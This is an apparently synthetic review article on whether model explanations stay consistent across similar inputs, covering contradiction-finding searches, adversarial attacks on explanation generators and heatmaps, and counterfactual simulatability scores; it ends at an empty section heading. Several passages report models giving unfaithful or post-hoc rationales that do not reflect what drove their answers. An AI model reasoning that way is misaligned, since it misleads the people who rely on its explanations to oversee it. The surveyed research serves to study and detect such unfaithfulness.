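# Consistency of Model-Generated Explanations Across Similar Inputs in Driving and Medical Imaging

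## What does it mean for a model's reasons to be consistent?

Some machine-learning models output a reason along with each decision. A driving model plans a stop and adds that a pedestrian is crossing; a model that reads chest X-rays reports fluid around a lung and names the sign that indicates it. These reasons are consistent if they agree across cases that should have the same reason, or at least compatible ones. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example of inconsistency. A self-driving car has stopped in traffic, and a passenger asks "Why did you stop?" The car replies that the traffic light is red. If the passenger instead asks "Why did you decide to stop here?" about the same scene, the car replies that the light is green.

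The action is the same in both versions, but the stated reason is reversed. Few studies measure exactly this. Most compare something related, such as a model's yes-or-no answers, the wording of its explanations, or the image regions that seem to drive its output. A result about one of these may not hold for the others.

### What counts as a rationale

A rationale, or explanation, is the reason a model gives for its output. It can be a sentence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes a driving dataset with an example in which a car moves back to the left lane because the school bus ahead is stopping. A rationale can also be a set of scores. In another of Camburu's examples, a model predicts four stars for the review "The movie was very good", and the explanation might credit three of the stars to "good" and one to "very". For an image, the scores apply to regions and usually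 appear as a heatmap (or saliency map) laid over it. Most heatmaps come from a separate method applied to a trained model, whereas most sentences come from the model itself.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which a model writes after its answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, which it writes before it. Many recent driving systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that take in camera images and text, write a short piece of reasoning, and then output a planned path.

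Reasoning that a model writes before its output did not necessarily shape that output. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that cuts the reasoning off partway and asks the model for its answer. If the answer has already stopped changing, the later steps probably did not affect it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of the reasoning written by four vision-language-action models. The planned path moved only a little compared with how far it moved when they blanked the cameras.

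### Which inputs count as similar

Two inputs are similar here if a model should give the same or compatible reasons for both. Researchers build such pairs in several ways.

One way is to keep the context and change the question. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, divide every input into a context part, which stays fixed, and a variable part. With a photograph as the context, the question might change from whether it shows an animal to whether it shows a Husky. The researchers then compare the two rationales. (Their own experiments used pairs of sentences, and an automated search supplied the variable part.)

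A narrower change is to reword a question without altering its meaning. *PSF-Med* (2026) lists examples from MedGemma 4B, a medical vision-language model (one that takes images and text and produces text). For the same chest X-ray, the model answers yes when asked whether the image shows a pneumothorax and no when asked whether there is evidence of a collapsed lung. The comparison covers only answers, not rationales. Whether two wordings mean the same thing is also a judgement call, since the same list gives "lung collapse" as a rewording of atelectasis, which is a different condition from pneumothorax.

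Other studies keep the question the same and degrade the image. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or a change of brightness to camera images from 1,996 driving scenes, and compared the sentences that the VLA Alpamayo R1 wrote before and after.

The most loosely matched pairs consist of two different but related cases. Camburu and colleagues imagine a recommender system that rates one film a bad choice for a user because it is a horror film, and another a good choice for the same user for the same reason. Both films may be horror films, but the reasons conflict because they imply that the user both dislikes and likes horror. Reasons given for two scans from different patients are hard to compare in the same way, because a reader must first work out the general rule behind each one.

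Consistency across similar inputs is different from consistency across repeated runs on the same input. Language models usually draw each word at random from a weighted list, so two runs on the same input can produce different rationales. Heatmap methods can also vary between runs because many of them rely on random samples, as Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?*

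Researchers control for sampling randomness in different ways. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected ten responses to each question and flagged a pair of questions only if, among other conditions, the two questions' shares of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run. This makes every comparison repeatable, but because they drew only one response per image, they could not measure how often a new seed alone would have changed the sentence.

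### Contradiction, difference and warranted change

Two rationales contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the cases they explain, but many pairs differ without contradicting each other. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, describe a classifier that labels two photographs as savannah, one because it contains a zebra and the other because it contains a baobab tree. Both reasons can be true, even if the second photograph also contains a zebra.

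Automatic measures often fail to distinguish harmless rephrasing from contradiction. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted an explanation as changed if even one word was different, and by that count darkening the images changed 39% of the explanations. An unknown share of those changes was only rephrasing, so the figure overstates the number of contradictions. They used this strict rule because similarity scores can miss real contradictions. The sentences "keep distance to the lead vehicle" and "keep lane since the road is clear" score above 0.85 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, even though one describes a vehicle ahead and the other a clear road.

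Whether two sentences conflict can also depend on the input. "There is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" conflict only if they refer to the same image, while "a woman is a person" and "a woman is not a person" conflict for any input.

Sometimes a rationale should change. If the traffic light turned green between the two questions, the car's second reply is correct even though it differs from the first. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) builds a test on this idea. A language model extracts the visual feature that the explanation cites, an image editor alters that feature, and the model being tested passes only if its new explanation reflects the edit. A driving model that wrote "the road is clear" for every image would be consistent between a scene and a foggy copy of it, but it would fail this test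 if an edit put an obstacle in the road.

### What a contradiction reveals

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's output. Camburu and colleagues argue that when two rationales contradict each other, either at least one is unfaithful, or the model's decision process went wrong on at least one of the inputs, or both.

If both rationales are faithful, the two decisions rested on the two stated claims. The claims cannot both be true, so at least one decision rested on a false claim, and the decision process is faulty. Otherwise, at least one rationale is unfaithful. In the traffic example, if the light was red, the car may have stopped for the right reason and then misreported it, but if the light was green, the car should not have stopped.

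The contradiction alone does not show which fault is present. Camburu and colleagues show this with the photograph. When asked whether there is an animal in the image, the model answers yes, because there is a dog. When asked whether it can see a Husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. If the photograph does contain a dog, the model may have detected it while processing the animal question and missed it while processing the Husky question. Each rationale would then accurately report what drove its answer, so both would be faithful despite contradicting each other, and the fault would be in the detection.

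The model could also produce the same transcript if it detected the dog both times, correctly judged that it was not a Husky, and then gave a false reason for that judgment. The decision would be sound, but the rationale would be unfaithful. An engineer would fix the explanation generator in this case and the image processing in the other.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the same ambiguity with real models. They asked pairs of reversed questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In this published example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to both. Its first explanation was based on hemispheres, and its second was that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

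The model may have leaned towards no and found an argument to fit. The researchers also suggest that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, much as the Husky question might affect whether it detects the dog. They favour the first explanation, partly because models lean systematically towards yes or no on whole groups of questions, and partly because traces of that lean appear in the models' internal states before the reasoning begins. However, they say they have not established the direction of cause. Their level of confidence seems right, and most studies of contradiction have less evidence.

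### Consistency without faithfulness, and other partial successes

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that agreement among a model's outputs is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could produce its answers through one internal process and its explanations through another, and the two could still match every time. For example, a driving model that brakes at junctions because of a learned pattern but always writes that it is yielding to traffic would look consistent.

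The dog case seems to refute the claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness, because both rationales are faithful but they are not consistent with each other. The claim holds across a pair of inputs only if the model's decision process works the same way on both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many existing tests rely on this condition and named it the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They report that researchers assume this, but they leave open whether it is valid.

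Plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an explanation is to people, also differs from consistency. A reader who saw only one of the two river arguments might find it convincing. Jang and colleagues compared the two properties on a set of commonsense questions. Human raters gave explanations from one model, WT5, a score of 0.55 out of 1, against 0.43 for another, CAGE, yet a search for contradictions succeeded on 0.95% of test cases for WT5 and 0.42% for CAGE. Both rates are low, and two models on one dataset don't prove a general trend, but they show that explanations people rate more highly are not necessarily more consistent.

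Answer consistency means that a model makes the same decision across similar inputs, whatever reasons it gives. The stopped car's decisions are consistent in this sense, but its explanations contradict each other. Jang and colleagues also found a real, though clumsy, example. They asked CAGE twice what a good job interview may cause a person to feel, keeping the correct option but replacing the wrong ones the second time. CAGE chose "hope" both times. It first explained that hope is the only thing that would make you feel hope, and then that hope is the only thing that would make you feel fear. The flipped answers in *PSF-Med* are failures of answer consistency, but they do not show what reasons MedGemma would have given.

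### The locality objection

A serious argument against asking for stable explanations at all is that a model's decision rule may vary across inputs, and a faithful explanation has to vary with it. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree first tests whether a certain feature is above 3. Two otherwise identical cases with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the tree may use entirely different features, so faithful explanations of the two should differ. Bove and colleagues make the same point about complex models, whose behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

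A difference between two explanations is not necessarily a defect, and a developer who forces explanations to be smooth may make them less faithful to the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that users expect explanations to remain stable under minor changes, and it treats some trade-off between stability and faithfulness as inevitable.

A decision tree can explain one case by a feature being below 3 and another by the same feature being above 3 without contradicting itself, as long as each explanation also states the other conditions that hold in its case. Explanations that leave out those conditions can contradict each other. Dasgupta and colleagues ask that a stated reason be sufficient, meaning that other inputs to which it applies should receive the same label. If "contains a zebra" justifies labeling one photograph as savannah, another photograph with a zebra should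 not be labeled as rainforest.

Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, studied contradictions between rules that each explain a model's prediction for one row of a data table. Rules that were valid near their own rows gave opposite predictions for cases they both covered. Adding a condition to the overly general rules lowered the average contradiction score by 10.58%, so those rules accounted for some of the conflict, though the modest drop suggests that they did not account for all of it.

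The objection also doesn't cover explanations that change when the model appears not to. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) searched for the slight alteration to a photograph that would most change its heatmap. The two versions look almost the same, and the classifier labelled both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the heatmaps were strikingly different. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) reports the same pattern more widely, with most methods unstable even where the model is stable. A defender of locality can correctly reply that equal probabilities do not prove equal reasoning, and that inferring one from the other repeats the prediction assumption. But the defender then has to show that the model used different reasons for two nearly identical pictures.

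Even a successful defence of this kind only moves the fault from the explanation to the model's perception. Suppose fog makes a driving model lose track of the car ahead, and its explanation changes from following that car to cruising on an open road. The new explanation may be faithful, but the model is still failing to detect the car.

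## How can a search expose contradictory explanations?

Finding a contradiction requires comparing two explanations, but an ordinary test set rarely leads a model to produce both. A driving model, for example, may explain a particular stop only once. A search instead starts from an explanation the model has already given, derives statements that would contradict it, and looks for an input that makes the model produce one of them.

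*Make Up Your Mind!*, the source of the Husky example, appears to have introduced the first search of this kind. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues posted the paper in 2019 and published it in 2020. They ran the search on pairs of sentences, so their results don't directly concern driving or medical images.

### The inference task

The model they tested performs natural language inference. It reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if it does neither. The label *contradiction* describes the two input sentences, not the model's explanations.

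The standard dataset, SNLI, holds about 570,000 such pairs. Its premises are image captions (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020, *NILE*), and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. The task is therefore close to answering a question about a photograph, except that the model reads a caption instead of seeing the photograph.

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the label of each premise-hypothesis pair by highlighting the words that mattered and then writing a sentence using them. For example, when two doctors operate on a patient in the premise and on a man in the hypothesis, the label is *neutral* and the explanation is "Not every patient is a man." Many of the explanations follow a pattern, such as "X implies Y" for *entailment* or "Just because X, doesn't mean Y" for *neutral*. The workers weren't asked to use these patterns, but the search later relied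 on them.

The search targeted a two-stage model. One network reads the premise and hypothesis and writes an explanation, and a second network reads only that explanation and picks the label. The model labelled 81.71% of test pairs correctly. The researchers graded its first 100 test explanations by hand, with partial credit, and the explanations scored 64.27%, so many were wrong before anyone tried to provoke a contradiction.

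### Working backwards from an explanation

The search first splits each input into a fixed part and a variable part. In one published example, the fixed part is the premise, "A guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair", and the variable part is the original hypothesis, "A guy is outside in the snow." The model chose *entailment* and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside."

Next, the researchers trained another model to take a premise and an explanation and output a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation. Given the snowboarding premise and "Snowboarding is done outside", it should return something like "A guy is outside in the snow." On test data, it reproduced the original hypothesis word for word 32.78% of the time. This is sufficient because any hypothesis that leads to the right explanation will work.

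The third step is to write statements that contradict the original explanation. One rule deletes "not" or "n't" if the explanation contains it. The other uses templates, which the researchers made by sorting the workers' sentence patterns by label. If an explanation fits a template for one label, the rule puts the explanation's key phrases into the templates for the other two labels.

"Snowboarding is done outside" fits the *entailment* template "X is Y", so the *contradiction* template "X is not Y" gives "snowboarding is not done outside". Camburu and colleagues don't state which rule produced this statement, but it couldn't have been the deletion rule, because the original contains no "not". The templates also yield clumsy statements, such as "snowboarding is the opposite of done outside". The researchers dropped the 2.6% of test cases to which neither rule applied.

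The reverse model then receives the unchanged premise and one of the contradictory statements. In the snowboarding case, it produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside." The researchers gave this hypothesis and the premise to the original model, which chose *contradiction* and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside." A program then compared this explanation with the list of contradictory statements and found an identical one, so the search had found a contradictory pair.

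The second hypothesis follows from the first, since anyone who is outside in the snow is outside, so a model that accepts the first should accept the second. The label flipped along with the reason, as expected from a model that predicts its label from its own explanation. Because the explanation was the label network's only input, it can't misrepresent the basis for the label, so the fault must lie in the stage that generated the explanation.

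For driving, Camburu and colleagues suggested but didn't test rules that swap the colour of a traffic light or turn an empty road into a crowded one. Such rules are easy to write, but the search also needs an input it can vary while the scene stays fixed. If a model answers passengers' questions, the search can vary the question. A planner that receives only the camera feed has no comparable input, and changing the scene itself could make a different reason correct.

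### What the search found

Starting from the 9,824 cases in the SNLI test set, the search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, counting every new hypothesis separately. Several hypotheses often led to the same pair (1.93 on average), and removing the repeats left 540 distinct pairs. The researchers read 100 of these and judged the new hypothesis realistic in 82% of them. One unrealistic hypothesis was "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." If the same share holds for all 540 pairs, about 443 have realistic hypotheses, equivalent to 4.5% of the number of test cases.

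The 82% comes from a sample of 100, so the number of realistic pairs could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 480. The 4.5% is the number of pairs divided by the number of test cases. The share of test cases with a contradiction could be lower, because one case can yield several pairs.

The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand and found none. They first read the explanations for the first 50 test cases, but most of these concerned unrelated things. They then read explanations that shared a concept for which the search had found contradictions. These were a random 20 of the 1,150 explanations that mention "woman" and all 16 that mention "snowboarding". Only one explanation mentioned "prisoner", so they had nothing to compare it with. They also tried a few hypotheses that other researchers had designed to confuse such models. For example, the model explained that not all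 birds are swans when asked whether a bird above water must be a swan, and that a swan is a bird when the two words were swapped. Camburu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't contradict itself often. Their manual checks were small, but they suggest that a person reading test results could easily miss the problem.

Some of the pairs the search counted are not strict contradictions. One published pair is "The man is not necessarily a prisoner" and "A man is a prisoner." Both could be true of the same man. They conflict only over what the premise establishes, since the first denies that it shows he is a prisoner and the second treats that as settled. Camburu and colleagues checked by hand whether the hypotheses were realistic, but they report no similar check of whether the explanations conflict. Some of the 443 pairs may therefore be weaker contradictions than the snowboarding example.

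### A faster search

Jang and colleagues kept the overall procedure and replaced the rules for writing contradictory statements. The old templates took manual work for every new dataset, and they missed simple ways of contradicting a sentence, such as using an antonym. The 2023 search has three rules:

- **Negation.** The search removes "not" from sentences that contain it and adds it to simple sentences that don't, such as "A is B".
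- **Antonyms.** It replaces one adjective or adverb with its opposite, which it looks up in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts and word relations.
- **Unrelated nouns.** It replaces the last noun of a sentence with one that ConceptNet lists as distinct or opposite, such as "plant" for "human".

The third rule needed manual correction because some of ConceptNet's word pairs are faulty. For example, it lists "man" as an antonym of "person". The researchers inspected a random sample of 3,000 detected contradictions and blocked the faulty word pairs they found. They also filtered out pairs of explanations that both contain a negation, because two such explanations can differ by an unrelated noun and still both be true, as with "A dog is not a car" and "A dog is not a bike".

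They report two measures:

- success rate = test cases with at least one contradiction ÷ all test cases
- hit rate = contradictory statements that the model produced ÷ contradictory statements that the rules generated

The success rate avoids the counting problem in the 4.5% figure, because each test case counts only once however many contradictions it yields. The hit rate measures how efficient the search is.

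Jang and colleagues ran both searches on WT5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model that writes explanations. They used e-SNLI and Cos-E, a set of commonsense questions with three answer options each. For Cos-E, they kept the question and the correct option fixed and varied the two wrong ones.

| Dataset | Search | Running time | Success rate | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 2020 | 10 days | 2.19% | 384 of 24 million |
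| e-SNLI | 2023 | 40 minutes | 12.88% | 1,494 of 88,000 |
| Cos-E | 2020 | 2.5 days | 0.32% | 5 of 5 million |
| Cos-E | 2023 | 5 minutes | 0.95% | 13 of 11,000 |

On e-SNLI, the old rules generated roughly 2,400 statements per test case, and the new ones generate about nine. Many of the old statements were ungrammatical ("not all dog are animal"), and a fluent model is unlikely to write them word for word. The new rules change about one word, which leaves a sentence the model might produce. For a premise about a man on a dirt bike, WT5 accepted "A man is on a motorbike" with the explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike. It then rejected "The man is riding a motorbike" with the explanation that a dirt bike is not a motorbike.

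In that example the two hypotheses mean almost the same thing, but neither search requires this. WT5 also contradicted itself when given the hypothesis "Two people are using a plant" for a scene with a water buffalo. It accepted the hypothesis and generated the explanation that a water buffalo is a plant. This hypothesis resembles a leading question, so the result shows that the model will adopt a false suggestion, but it is weaker evidence about how the model treats two ordinary wordings of one question. The researchers judged 81.5% of the new hypotheses natural on average, and they scaled the e-SNLI results down accordingly.

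### Do better explanations contradict each other less?

On Cos-E, WT5 had better-rated explanations than CAGE but more contradictions. WT5's result comes from only 13 contradictory pairs, so the two models differ by a few questions.

On e-SNLI, by contrast, the better-rated model had fewer contradictions. Human raters gave NILE, built by Kumar and Talukdar, 0.80 out of 1 and WT5 0.76, and the search succeeded on 3.13% of cases for NILE and 12.88% for WT5. Together, the two datasets support the cautious claim by Jang and colleagues that higher quality does not *necessarily* mean fewer contradictions, but they don't show that the two properties are unrelated.

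The ranking of NILE and WT5 depends on the measure. NILE has the lower success rate but the higher hit rate, 2.27% against 1.70%. The most likely reason is that the rules generated fewer contradictory statements from NILE's explanations, so the search had fewer chances per test case to find a contradiction. If so, NILE appears more consistent partly because its explanations fit the rules less well.

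### What the counts measure

A successful search proves that a model can contradict itself on a particular pair of inputs, but a failed search does not rule out contradictions. For WT5 on e-SNLI, changing the search rules raised the success rate almost sixfold while the model stayed the same. The first search clearly missed many contradictions, and nothing suggests that the second found them all. Jang and colleagues apply the same caution to their own remedy, which adds background knowledge to the input. They count a case as defended if the search finds no contradiction, although one may still exist.

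The searches miss some contradictions because they require exact matches. If the snowboarding model had answered "Nobody snowboards outdoors", the program would have found no identical statement on its list and recorded a failure. The searches also miss contradictions that depend on knowledge outside the sentence, because the rules can't produce them. An X-ray model might attribute the same shadow to fluid in one answer and to collapsed lung tissue in the next, but no antonym list would link the two.

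The counts are therefore lower bounds on the contradictions that someone could provoke, provided that the matched pairs really conflict. They do not estimate how often users would meet one, because the search picks the hypotheses most likely to produce contradictions, while users ask whatever they want to know. The failed manual scans suggest that the everyday rate was far lower. Measuring that rate would require a sample of questions that people really ask about the same scene, which neither study collected.

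The first model dates from 2018, and the models that Jang and colleagues attacked date from 2019 and 2020. All are also tiny by current standards, so we can't infer from these success rates whether a current model would be more or less vulnerable.

### Searches on current models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a search of this kind on a current large model, whether it reads only text or also images. Several recent studies come close.

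The nearest search that uses images is by Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*. They attacked models that answer questions about photographs and explain their answers. One attack only replaced words in the question with synonyms, and the other only erased an object in the photograph that was irrelevant to the question. Some of the explanations plainly contradicted each other. When the question was why a woman on skis was "wearing" goggles, one model's explanation was that they protected her eyes. With "using" in place of "wearing", its explanation was that she was taking a photograph with a camera.

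Yeh and colleagues scored each new explanation mainly by its overlap with explanations that people had written, and did not count contradictions. The overlap score can fall even when there is no contradiction. In one case, a model agreed that a room was neat because "there is a toilet and a sink", which is a poor reason but contradicts nothing. They attacked models built on DistilGPT2, a small language model, and left larger vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL to future work.

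Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 large models on 4,834 pairs of reversed comparisons, which they prepared in advance and didn't adapt to what a model had said. The share of pairs they flagged ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. They flagged pairs by the answers, so these are not rates of contradictory explanations. When they read the reasoning in flagged pairs, they often found altered facts, such as two release dates for the same film. A search could look for such conflicts directly by starting from the first date a model stated.

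In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) use contradictions to detect incorrect explanations. They rewrite a faulty program in ways that either keep the fault or change it, and ask a language model to explain how to repair each version. They then ask the same model whether each explanation also applies to the original program. It should accept explanations from versions with the same fault and reject the others. If it gets more than half of these judgments wrong, they flag its original explanation as incorrect.

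They tested this on 1,756 explanations from three repair systems, one built on GPT-4o and two on CodeLlama 13B. Depending on the system, 88% to 96% of the flagged explanations were incorrect. However, 69.3% of all the explanations were incorrect, so even random flagging would often have been right. The method takes its rewrites from a fixed catalogue, so it samples variations rather than searching for a particular contradiction.

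Some existing searches target a particular explanation when the explanation is a heatmap. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) altered photographs so that the heatmap for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, moved to an irrelevant region while the prediction stayed the same. Moving a heatmap changes what the model appears to rely on, but it does not contradict any statement.

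A modern search for verbal contradictions could use existing methods. In *FaithLM* (2024), a language model writes the opposite of an explanation, and separate classifiers check whether the two conflict. These steps could replace the hand-written rules and the exact match, and the search would then count "Nobody snowboards outdoors" as a hit.

The weak point of such a search would be the judge that decides whether two explanations contradict each other. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* reports a score of 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash when one language model picked the features to edit and judged the results, and 0.555 when another did both jobs. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found that adding Claude Opus 4.5 as an outside judge made their detector less accurate overall on all three repair systems. Exact matching misses many contradictions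 but seldom needs interpretation. A search that relied on a model's judgment would find more, but researchers would have to check a sample of the pairs by hand before reporting a rate.

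## How is consistency scored across related inputs?

Researchers can score a model on a fixed set of related inputs instead of searching for contradictions, which makes it easier to compare two models or check whether a fix worked. These scores can measure whether a model's later answers fit an explanation it gave earlier, or whether two of its explanations fit each other.

The two kinds of score can disagree. The stopped car whose explanation changed from a red light to a green one does well on the first kind, because a red light correctly predicts that it stops, but fails the second.

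### Predicting a model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict its answers to altered versions of the question. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, designed a procedure to measure this, which several later studies build on. In one of their examples, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it is not.

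The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A language model reads the explanation and writes follow-up questions that it should help to answer.
3. A reader, either a person or another model, works out which answer the explanation implies for each follow-up. The researchers drop any follow-up for which it implies nothing.
4. The original model answers the remaining follow-ups, and the researchers count the matches.

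Two measures come out of this:

- precision = follow-ups where the implied answer matches the model's answer ÷ follow-ups with an implied answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of those follow-ups

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Suppose the follow-ups ask whether sparrows, owls, penguins and bats can fly. The explanation implies yes for the three birds but implies nothing about bats, so the bat question isn't scored. If the model answers yes for sparrows and owls but no for penguins, precision is 2/3. The penguin answer is correct, but it lowers the score because the explanation would lead a reader to expect a yes.

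One way to calculate the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the total number of distinct words in both, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can sparrows fly?" and "Can owls fly?" share one word out of three. So does every other pair of bird questions here, which makes generality 2/3. If the explanation had been only "eagles can fly", the follow-up questions might have been about bald, golden and harpy eagles. The model would probably answer yes to all three, for a precision of 1, but each pair of questions shares two words out of four, so generality falls to 1/2. Precision alone would favor this explanation, even though it covers fewer birds.

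On a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it. To check whether the score responds to bad explanations, the researchers also made the models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with human ratings of an explanation's plausibility (about 0.02), while the raters' correlation with each other was about 0.38. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a different test, where a model proposes an edit to the input that should change its own decision. One style of prompt produced edits closer to the evidence people would cite, but those edits changed the decision less often.

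The third step requires judgement, and people agreed only moderately about what an explanation implied, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4 agreed with people about as well, at 0.49. Readers had to fill gaps with their own knowledge. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to say that pigs can too. A model that wrongly classes pigs as non-omnivores would answer no and be scored as inconsistent, even though its answer fits its explanation.

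A precision of 80% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions, and a reader who knew the correct answers might do well without seeing any explanation.

### Do explanations help predict recent models?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply that baseline. They gave five predictor models a question, the answer from the model under study, and a slightly altered question. The predictors guessed the model's answer to the altered question once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

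normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. An explanation too vague to change any prediction scores zero.

The questions came from seven datasets, most of them tables that the researchers turned into text. One question asks whether a patient has heart disease, given the patient's age, type of chest pain, cholesterol and other features. The altered question usually describes another case from the same table that differs in at most two features. None of the questions included images.

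Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across models, which corresponds to 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. It varied more by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

Most of the gain did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. The researchers interpret the remainder as evidence that a model's own explanations contain information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. This is reasonable, since the difference appeared in every family. But most of the score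 reflects what another capable model would have written about the same case, so a high score is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

Between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which contradicts its first explanation. The score would count this as a failure whatever reason it gave for swerving.

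Some prediction errors come from randomness in the model's answers rather than from its explanations. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would score a gain of only 78%, while the model's explanations achieved 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

These were structured tasks with two possible answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary prompts instead. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma-3-27B gave a short function's range of outputs as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

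A predictor model then predicted whether edits like this one would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, although they had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. The experiment tested those tools rather than the model's written explanations, but it suggests that an explanation method can help with planted or simple cases and fail on the odd mistakes that an investigator would most want to understand.

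### How the choice of follow-up changes the result

Mayne and colleagues describe three problems with how follow-ups are chosen. Changing one feature at a time can miss reasons that involve several features together. Random insertions or unrestricted edits can produce cases that make no sense, such as a medically inconsistent patient. If the follow-up is too different from the original case, the prediction depends on facts that aren't in the explanation. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader can't answer without knowing the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

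Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, kept the explanations fixed and compared seven ways of altering the questions. In three of them, language models wrote the altered questions freely. The other four followed templates, such as replacing "all birds" with "some birds" or adding a relevant fact to the question. Twenty-eight people then tried to predict GPT-4's answers.

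| Type of follow-up | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant fact added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| False assumption introduced or removed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All seven types | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Each type had only 100 questions, so a difference of a few points between rows could be chance. In this study, explanations affected participants' confidence much more than their accuracy. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, but participants made only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700.

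Language models benefited far more from the same kinds of explanation. Average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when a strong model acted as the reader and by about 31 when a weaker one did. These models first decided whether they could infer an answer, so part of the gain may come from abstaining less often. Their predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so a score from a simulated reader can't replace a test with drivers or clinicians.

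The kind of alteration also matters when the score is used as a training target. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) raised the score by 35 points when the altered question removed a planted hint, but by only 2 points on more general variations.

A good score also doesn't mean that the model behaves well. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". If the explanation is true, a reader can predict every refusal, but the model will refuse a history student who uses the word and help an attacker who avoids it.

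### Written reasons and highlighted evidence

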